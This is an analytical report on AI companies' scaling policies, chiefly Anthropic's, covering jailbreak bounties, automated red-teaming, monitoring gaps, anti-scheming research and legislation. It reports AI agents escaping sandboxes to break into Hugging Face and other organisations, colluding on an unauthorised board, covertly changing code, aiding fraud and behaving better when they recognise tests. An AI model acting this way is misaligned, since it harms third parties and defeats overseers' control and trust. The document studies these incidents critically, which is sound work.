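The final version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses about one harmless request in 2,000. The improvement in robustness is less certain than the reduction in cost. At the oldest system's rate, testers would be expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The researchers also changed the questions and prizes between some trials.

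An unclaimed bounty can also make a system look more secure than it is. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without probes, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even after a successful jailbreak, a model may give an attacker poor help. On a test of advanced science questions, one jailbreak cut Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find jailbreaks that lowered accuracy less.

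### When software outdoes the bounty hunters

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by its target date of 1 January 2027, but it met the goal on 6 October. Its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons described earlier and tied in the other. Anthropic reported that the system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

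Anthropic has become better at attacking its classifiers, which will make them safer if it fixes the weaknesses it finds. In its announcement, Anthropic did not report how many it found, how complete the answers were, or whether the current classifiers resist the same system. Anthropic also judged the comparison itself, though it plans to publish a fuller account.

The result makes the earlier trials less reassuring about attackers who have similar software. The best classifiers let through one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a person making 200 attempts a day would need about two years and eight months on average to find one, while software making 20,000 a day would need about ten days. This assumes that the software's attempts are as good as a person's and that Anthropic, which monitors for such attacks, doesn't notice and close the accounts. Anthropic says in its Roadmap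 that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

### Eleven months with the filters off

The classifiers can only stop misuse where they are running, and from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August Risk Report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* later drew attention to it. About 50,000 people had access to the models and exchanged around 133 million messages with them. An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed suspicious conversations. Many of the vendors that hired the contractors could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker.

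Anthropic later used Claude to search the conversations, and Claude flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did no harm, but it now considers it more likely that there are similar gaps it hasn't found. It has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

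In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to other models. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no classifiers to block biological questions. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

Small gaps in coverage can undo much of what the classifiers achieve. Suppose they stop 99% of the dangerous requests they check, but 5% of dangerous requests come through a route they don't cover. About 6% of all dangerous requests then succeed, so the classifiers reduce misuse about 17-fold instead of 100-fold.

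A company can also change which dangers require stronger safeguards. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from models that could significantly help capable attackers to models that could substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. By August, the company thought that its models might be giving capable attackers significant help, but that they had not met the new threshold. The change may be sensible, but it lets Anthropic comply with its policy while a danger the old threshold covered grows.

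Some evidence comes from real use. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* covers an Anthropic report on misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military research institute make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can also lead to vaccines, so Anthropic could not be sure that it had stopped a weapon. A list of blocked requests also does not show how many got through.

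The ASL-3 protections have probably made Claude much less useful to a novice who wants a biological weapon. Hundreds of motivated people could not reliably do what such a novice would have to do. The protections are much less convincing against skilled attackers with automated tools, and ASL-3 security was not meant to stop state hackers who specifically target Anthropic.

### What the policy asks about deception

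Anthropic's policy sets no limit on how often a model may deceive people. At the higher thresholds, it calls for public reports on sabotage and for alignment assessments, which are tests and investigations of whether a model behaves as its developers intended.

The public Risk Reports grew out of sabotage risk reports, which assess whether a model might work against its developer, whether it could do so unnoticed, and what would stop it. Anthropic (2025) published the first one, on Claude Opus 4, as a pilot before its policy required such reports, and had an internal team and METR review it. Anthropic rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible, and largely agreed with the reviewers' criticisms. It wrote another for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the Risk Reports now include this kind of assessment.

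In August, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that its models had no severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it had trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It thought each reason made such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they made it "very unlikely".

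This reasoning works only if the four kinds of evidence don't share a weakness. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 50%, and each kind of evidence cuts the odds to a third. If the four are independent, the chance falls to about 1%. If they all have the same blind spot, so that together they are worth no more than one, it falls only to 25%. A model that is good at hiding its aims could create such a blind spot.

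Anthropic also relies on monitoring in case it is wrong about a model's aims. It checks records of what its models do internally, blocks some actions, reviews code changes and runs many tasks in sandboxes (computer environments cut off from other systems). But it considered these measures only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered, and "likely" to do so if the problem was milder or already known.

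### Whether training makes models more honest

The best-known experiment on reducing deception is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, before doing a task. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

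After the training, the models also remarked more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that recognising a test made the models less likely to act covertly. Observed deception can therefore fall by more than actual deception does. This effect could explain all of o3's improvement only if the model recognised about 97% of the tests and behaved well in them. Some of the improvement was probably real, but the experiment can't establish how much.

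Both models are now old. According to a summary of Anthropic's more recent *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, Claude looked for remedies by itself, training models against public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure. It improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. This is encouraging for problems that researchers can already measure well. But Claude was trying to improve the benchmark scores, so they are weaker evidence about failures that the benchmarks miss.

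Newer models don't consistently look more honest. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covered the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which was more willing to deceive than earlier models in some tests. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when they operated a computer. In the summer of 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described further failures in simulated high-stakes work, where leading models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. The researchers chose these cases to show what can go wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

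Developers seem able to reduce a deceptive behaviour once they have found it and can measure it. To learn about the ones they haven't found, they need evidence that a model can't easily fake. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw and check whether their methods reveal it, or look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Anthropic does both. For a time it also checked samples of its training data for anything that might reward bad behaviour. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing its other reviews had missed.

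Mistakes in testing can hide deception too. Before publishing the August Risk Report, Anthropic asked Mythos 5, one of the models covered in the report, to review a draft of the misalignment assessment using internal documents and messages. According to the review, as reported by The Next Web, the assessment was largely faithful, but one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may pass it without being any more trustworthy. Another criticism in the review was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic accepted these criticisms as fair.

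### The 2026 testing incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

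On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. It had told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked that statement back, according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduced.

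Anthropic's policy barely covers break-ins like these. None of its four capability thresholds is about hacking, and these incidents were far smaller than the sabotage covered by the threshold for misaligned AI. But Anthropic counts sandboxes among its protections against misaligned models, and in these tests the models got out to real systems.

The policy required Anthropic to reassess the risk. In August the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in hacking tests. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. The review by Mythos 5 described real disagreement among senior staff about the decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report, but thezvi noted that it had not.

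OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers hacking. Its April 2025 version required safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, but during development only for those at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had not placed any model at the "Critical" level by July, so the framework's strictest rules did not apply to the test. Both companies paused some of their work after the incidents.

The break-ins are stronger evidence that the companies could not reliably contain their models or see what they were doing than that the models were trying to deceive anyone, since the models had been told to hack something. Containment and monitoring matter for deception too, because Anthropic relies on them in case a model's good behaviour in tests turns out to be misleading.

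### How much of this the policy caused

Anthropic says its scaling policy was an effective "forcing function" for ASL-3. The timing fits this account. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for four layers of protection against misuse, and seven months later it had a version of each. Sharma and colleagues state that they did the work as part of the company's commitments under the policy. To limit outgoing data, the security team also had to find out how data was leaving Anthropic's systems, which helped it detect other problems.

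Customer demand is an unlikely explanation for the classifiers. The early version made the model more expensive to run and slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, all to block uses that almost no customer wanted. Legal requirements also explain little of the timing. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025. Since then, companies have had legal reasons to keep such safeguards, so later improvements are harder to credit to a voluntary policy.

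Anthropic would probably have done some of the security work without the policy. Business customers often ask suppliers for the certifications that Anthropic listed as part of meeting the standard, and any company would want to protect something as valuable as model weights. In the policy, Anthropic expected 5–10% of employees to work on security. It reached 5.2%, but only by counting "security-adjacent" jobs.

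No one can observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy. Comparing Anthropic with other companies doesn't help much, because rivals that built similar classifiers had similar policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats those rivals as evidence of Anthropic's influence. Those companies may also have been responding to the same tests, which showed that models were becoming useful to people who wanted a biological weapon.

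The policy deserves less credit for progress on deception. Schoen and colleagues' experiment was ordinary research, and Anthropic wrote its first sabotage report before its policy required one. The company promised the later report on Opus 4.6 because it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the policy's automation threshold, so the policy had some influence on that report. Anthropic's public goals have worked better for red-teaming, where success was fairly easy to define, than for alignment, where the company has retired its goal and is still looking for a better one.

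## Whether companies keep commitments that cost them

Anthropic could meet its red-teaming goal without turning away customers or falling behind a rival, so its success shows little about what it would do if keeping its word hurt its business. Cases where an AI company had to choose between a promise and its revenue, schedule or lead are more useful.

### What Anthropic kept and what it missed

The best example of Anthropic keeping a promise to its own disadvantage is its use of the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had installed the ASL-3 safeguards and tested again to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the thresholds, so releasing it without comparable protection would have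 broken the policy, even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic applied the safeguards and accepted higher running costs and some unwanted refusals.

Other promises required less sacrifice. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic confirmed in 2025 that it had set up the executive risk council and in-house security team it had planned the previous October. In April 2026, Anthropic reported meeting two Roadmap goals by launching its unconventional security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

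Anthropic published a list of its shortfalls in October 2024, after a year under the first policy. Besides the missing test techniques and the unproven safety margin described earlier, it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced some of the tasks in its tests of model autonomy, although the policy was ambiguous about whether it had to be amended first. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track compliance.

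The three-day delay was minor and gave the testers time to do better work, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it. Much more seriously, its biological filters were off on contractor platforms for eleven months. Since October 2024, Anthropic had allowed itself looser safeguards for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, as long as it combined access controls with monitoring. But logging was off too, so the contractor platforms probably didn't meet even this looser rule. Anthropic seems to have turned the filters off by mistake, however, so the episode is better evidence about its competence than about its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

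The newer promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees has conflicted with commercial interests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought both Anthropic and OpenAI had fallen short of it. He wrote that full access is expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning company, because it has intellectual property to protect.

### Promises that changed before they came due

Anthropic has revised burdensome promises more often than it has broken them. The table lists four revisions and the time between each one and when the old promise would have mattered.

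| Earlier promise | Change | Time remaining | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply stronger safeguards once a model can survive and copy itself | October 2024: run more tests and speed up preparations instead | Unknown | At the level it had first considered, these abilities did not call for ASL-3. |
| Define ASL-4 and its warning tests before training an ASL-3 model | 31 March 2025: dropped | 52 days before the release of Opus 4, and perhaps none before its training | Capability thresholds do not come in neat levels. |
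| Protect ASL-3 models from theft by most sophisticated insiders | 14 May 2025: sophisticated and state-compromised insiders excluded | 8 days before the release of Opus 4 | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger was many people using one without safeguards. |
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | 24 February 2026: replaced by conditional promises | Possibly less than two years | Less careful rivals might not pause. |

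Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* highlighted the second change when Opus 4 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the 2023 promise had also covered detailed tests to warn that a model was nearing a threshold, and that the new policy included no such tests.

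According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic did not withdraw its promise to define the next level's tests until March 2025, later than the spokesperson said. The changelog's stated reason is that keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity. In Anthropic's public summary of its updates, the entry for that update mentions two new or divided thresholds and a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds, but not the withdrawn promise. Readers had to check the marked-up policy to find that change.

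The third change looks worse because of its timing. That month, Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had weakened its own requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic's argument about biological weapons is plausible, since a jailbreak could give thousands of people access, while a theft by an employee might give access to only a few. Anthropic added that the research threshold was mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which does not generally depend on anyone stealing the weights.

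But both arguments were available in October 2024, when Anthropic last clarified which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. At the time, it excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. When Anthropic widened the exclusion seven months later, it cited no new evidence. The change may have been right for Opus 4, but the approaching release is the most likely reason for its timing.

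Anthropic's record with the automated research threshold is better. In July 2026 it ruled out one way of meeting the threshold, but four months later it announced that it had met it anyway. This was easier to admit than under the old policy, because the new one imposed few immediate burdens after such a finding.

### Restraint nobody had promised

Some of Anthropic's biggest sacrifices were not required by its policy. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its lead. In an exchange covered by thezvi, he also listed strictly filtering biological questions, clashing with the US Department of War, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and contributing 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

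These examples are evidence against the view that Anthropic always puts money first, but they do not show that it has slowed down overall. Anthropic can turn down one source of revenue and still spend heavily on moving faster. Nathan Calvin's list of contrary evidence included deals for $500 billion of computing power and an in-house team designing chips.

Delaying a release can also cost a company sales without reducing the danger from its research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was withholding an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding the model prevented customers from misusing it, but Anthropic's researchers could still use it to build its successors.

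### What Anthropic did after its November finding

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated research threshold. This was the strongest test so far of how the company behaves when it reaches a danger threshold in its own policy. The policy lists measures for this situation but sets no deadline for completing them. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had already met its goal for red-teaming and retired its goal for alignment.

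Anthropic still had to explain publicly, in its next Risk Report, whether it had crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it met the strict standard it recommends to the industry. That report was due by 14 February 2027, six months after the last one. Anthropic also had to publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it decided that a model in internal use posed significantly greater research or misalignment risks than any it had analysed publicly. The November finding did not trigger this requirement by itself, because it was about the pace of progress and not a particular model.

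The policy did not clearly require a delay, because neither of its conditional promises to delay clearly applied. In its filing, as Zinner reported, Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and evaluating the implications. Its main decisions that autumn were as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Action | Did the policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Disclosed that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month | No |
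| 9 November | Released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | No, but the policy allowed it |
| 10 November | Announced that it had met the research threshold | It had to discuss this in a Risk Report, but not by that date |
| 19 November | Listed its shares on Nasdaq | No |
| 30 November | Announced a 14-day wait and confirmed that pretraining would not start before January | No |

Anthropic mentioned the delay in pretraining in its original share filing, two weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold, so the delay was not a response to that finding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the move from November to January. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

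Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. According to techtrenches.dev, work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Amodei called the rule an experiment. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, but for now it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. The difference fits Anthropic's general position that it can't do alone what it recommends for the whole industry.

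Longer waits slow research more, as an invented example shows. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model every six weeks, roughly as often as its three unreleased models seem to have appeared, and each one lets it do research 10% faster than the last. If its researchers must wait 14 days before using each new model, they use the previous one for a third of the time, so research is about 3% slower on average than with no wait. A 60-day wait keeps them one or two models behind and makes research about 13% slower, and a 90-day wait makes it about 18% slower.

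The two-week rule would therefore do little to slow the feedback between better models and faster research, though it would give staff time to examine a model before relying on it. In the example, new models still arrive on schedule. If slower research delayed them too, a long wait would set the company back further.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm either step. A blogger at techtrenches.dev pointed out that outsiders saw neither the original pretraining date nor any log of which projects used a new model during its first two weeks. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. The blogger still believed that the company had moved the training run, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. No similar reason exists to trust the 14-day rule, which Anthropic adopted after it sold its shares.

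The listing gave Anthropic reasons both to look careful and to keep up with its rivals. The blogger observed that Anthropic's warnings had repeatedly come around the time of product launches or fundraising, but acknowledged that this could not prove anyone had timed them. The Straits Times reported that the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay. The company was also joining a share index that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the price can't show how investors judged the delay. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

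### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, after discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Less than three weeks after that discovery, on 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra six days later.

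In September, OpenAI paused almost all tool use by its most capable models, including in training and testing, with specific exceptions. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised not to resume training until it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Within days, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

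OpenAI's written rules help explain its August decisions. Its framework required safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, so once OpenAI admitted that Astra might be at that level, it had a reason to stop work that lacked those safeguards. The rules explain less of what OpenAI did in September, when it acted on an agent's escape and on the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra, because neither was a finding that a model had crossed a new capability threshold.

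Public pressure may also have contributed. By mid-September, a US senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down, which gave OpenAI good reason to show that it was in control. But pressure had been building for weeks, and the September pause came within about five days of the escape, so the escape better explains when OpenAI acted.

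Anthropic behaved similarly after its own models broke into outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies seem more willing to interrupt their work after an embarrassing failure than because of a forecast. Scaling policies were supposed to make them act before the failure, which matters because learning from incidents is enough only while the incidents are small.

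### Scoring voluntary commitments

The record of one or two companies may not be typical. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers the 16 companies that had accepted eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency, first agreed in 2023. The researchers divided the commitments into specific practices and scored each company on its public disclosures about them.

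OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average score was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, one of the more expensive commitments, with an average of 17%. On that commitment, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company with excellent security would score badly if it revealed little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. Another could score well by describing its procedures in detail, even if it ignored them. The study therefore can't show that 11 companies left their models unprotected, only that the public usually had no way to tell whether the companies had kept their word.

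The comparisons of safety frameworks by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute mostly don't measure whether companies keep their commitments, so a company can score well for a strict policy it doesn't follow. The yearly outside check in Anthropic's policy covers only procedures, so a company that revises a burdensome rule before breaking it will still pass.

### Learning or escape

A fixed rule would also be dangerous in a field where much of the early guidance turned out to be wrong. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should develop safety policies the way they develop products, by releasing a rough version and improving it with use. Waiting for mature risk management could take decades. He suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they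 list open questions and eventually resolve them.

Anthropic easily passes the first of these tests, with nine versions in less than three years. Its record on the second is mixed. It changed its testing rules in response to early problems. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews, and in July it promised to disclose where it had redacted a Risk Report. But it never wrote the warning tests for ASL-4 that it had promised in 2023, and it turned the hardest security requirement into advice for the whole industry. Overall, Anthropic has tightened mainly its rules on reporting and review, and loosened mainly those on safeguards and pauses.

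Critics think this pattern matters more than any single revision. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that only the promise to pause had really bound the company. thezvi wrote that because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, readers ultimately have to trust the company. He quoted the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thought voluntary self-governance would largely have failed if Anthropic did not meet its own recommendations for the industry while in the lead.

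A promise that a company can revise still has some force, but only when keeping it costs less than revising it. Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion, breaking its promise to pause would cost $3 billion in lost trust, and rewriting the promise a year earlier would cost $500 million. The company will rewrite it. The promise holds only when a pause costs less than $500 million, though outsiders may think it holds up to $3 billion.

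These numbers are invented, but they fit much of the record. Anthropic paid for ASL-3 but rewrote the promise that might have required it to pause for years. Its delays of Mythos and the next pretraining run don't fit, because no promise required them. Its restraint in 2026 seems to have depended more on what its leaders thought was worthwhile than on what they had promised. That may be enough while those leaders are careful and the company can afford it, but outsiders can't rely on it to last through a change of leaders or a bad year for the business.

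A notice period would make it easier to tell whether a company is loosening a rule because it learned the rule was mistaken or because it wants to avoid complying. Anthropic can now publish a looser rule on the day it takes effect. If it had to give six months' notice, it could still correct a mistaken rule, but it couldn't have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the model that had to meet it. An exception for emergencies would need approval from someone with no stake in the next release.

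## Whether the policies spread to rivals and into law

A company that always chose restraint would still control only its own models. Anthropic hoped that rivals would see its RSP and introduce similar policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists this "race to the top" among the RSP's original purposes.

### How a race to the top would work

Amodei's November 2026 essay described how responsible practices spread from Anthropic to its rivals. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic has published instead of having to invent them.

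In the race model described earlier, safety only slows a company down. If safety also attracts good researchers, a careful company loses less ground and might even gain some. Rivals would then have a reason to copy its safety practices, but mainly those that are cheap and easy for job candidates to see. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a practice helps a company hire people worth $50 million a year to it. A rival would copy the practice if it cost $5 million, as publishing a policy might, but not if it cost $5 billion, as a long pause might. Candidates can also read a published policy, but they can't tell whether a company would really pause until it has to.

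Amodei accepts that although a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence in order to raise standards that he considers far too low. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it.

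In June 2025, Amodei doubted that market pressure would be enough to keep companies disclosing their safety practices. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported his argument that a law might be needed because companies' own reasons for disclosing could change as models became more powerful.

### What rivals copied

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the practice became an industry norm. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.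 There was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Meta and xAI published frameworks in the month of the deadline, and GovAI counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit Amodei's account best, though the British government had also asked leading developers for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Recruiting is a less likely explanation for Meta's and xAI's policies, because both companies had promised governments in the Seoul commitments that they would publish one by a set date. Anthropic's example may still have influenced them indirectly, since those commitments have the same structure as an RSP.

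The table compares Anthropic's rules of July 2026 with those its rivals published in 2025.

| Company | What triggers action | If safeguards aren't ready | If rivals lack safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research | Promises to delay in two situations only | Keeps to a lower standard by default |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels for weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement | No release at "High"; a halt to development at "Critical" | May relax its safeguards, on conditions |
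| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | No general release until an internal body accepts the safety argument | May not adopt its own protocols unless others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | Whether the model would make a specified cyber, chemical or biological attack possible | No release at "High"; a stop to development at "Critical" | Counts only what its model adds to existing tools |
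| xAI | Test scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No clear link to a release decision | Its score limits do not depend on rivals |

Thresholds and tests spread to all five companies, but outside review spread less. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept wide discretion over when to involve outsiders, while Anthropic now has to commission a review in some circumstances. The fastest copying was in September 2026, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, though both companies then fell short of it.

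Two of the four rivals, OpenAI and Meta, had written down a duty to stop development, but by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had criticised both, along with other companies, for retreating from such promises.

Exceptions that apply when rivals are careless have also spread. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added comparable clauses within the next six months. Nobody has shown that they copied Anthropic, but companies under the same pressure can copy an exception as easily as a safeguard. GovAI worried that rivals would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite in this way.

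OpenAI's exception was narrower than Anthropic's current default. OpenAI could relax its safeguards only if it confirmed that a rival had developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, judged that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announced the change. It also had to remain more protective than that rival, so it could lower its standard but not become the least careful developer.

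OpenAI's pause on some of its Astra work in August 2026 is the best evidence that rivals adopted these policies in practice as well as on paper, although the Hugging Face attack had also given OpenAI a reason to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's tighter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework that month.

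### What reached law

Lawmakers have mostly turned the habit of publishing a safety policy into a duty, and left the content of the policy to the company.

| Law | Must a company have and follow a policy? | Does the law set its own safety standard? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, and publish it | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | It must disclose its safety procedures, by Amodei's description | No, by the same description |
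| European Union, AI Act | Yes, if it signs the code of practice | Partly: it must reduce systemic risk, but no figure defines how far |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including risk from using models internally. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A developer that changes its policy has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change, so the public gets no advance notice. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer with $500 million, the smallest that the law treats as large.

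In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

Illinois's law belongs to the same group. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called all three state laws transparency legislation. He said Anthropic had supported them because lawmakers did not yet know which dangers to target, and that disclosure would produce the evidence for stricter rules later. He thought it was now time for those rules, and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

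The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers write a safety framework and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused.

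Developers still define acceptable risk for themselves under the code, so Campos's 2023 objection applies here too. But European officials can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the market, which makes it harder for the company to interpret its own definition loosely. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum.

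On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It resembles the governance chapter of an RSP, but has no thresholds that would require a company to stop.

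Companies and lawmakers have adopted publication, testing and incident reporting, the less demanding parts of an RSP. A duty to stop remains mainly in the European rules, which can keep a model off the European market but do much less to restrict what an American company does with it in its own laboratories.

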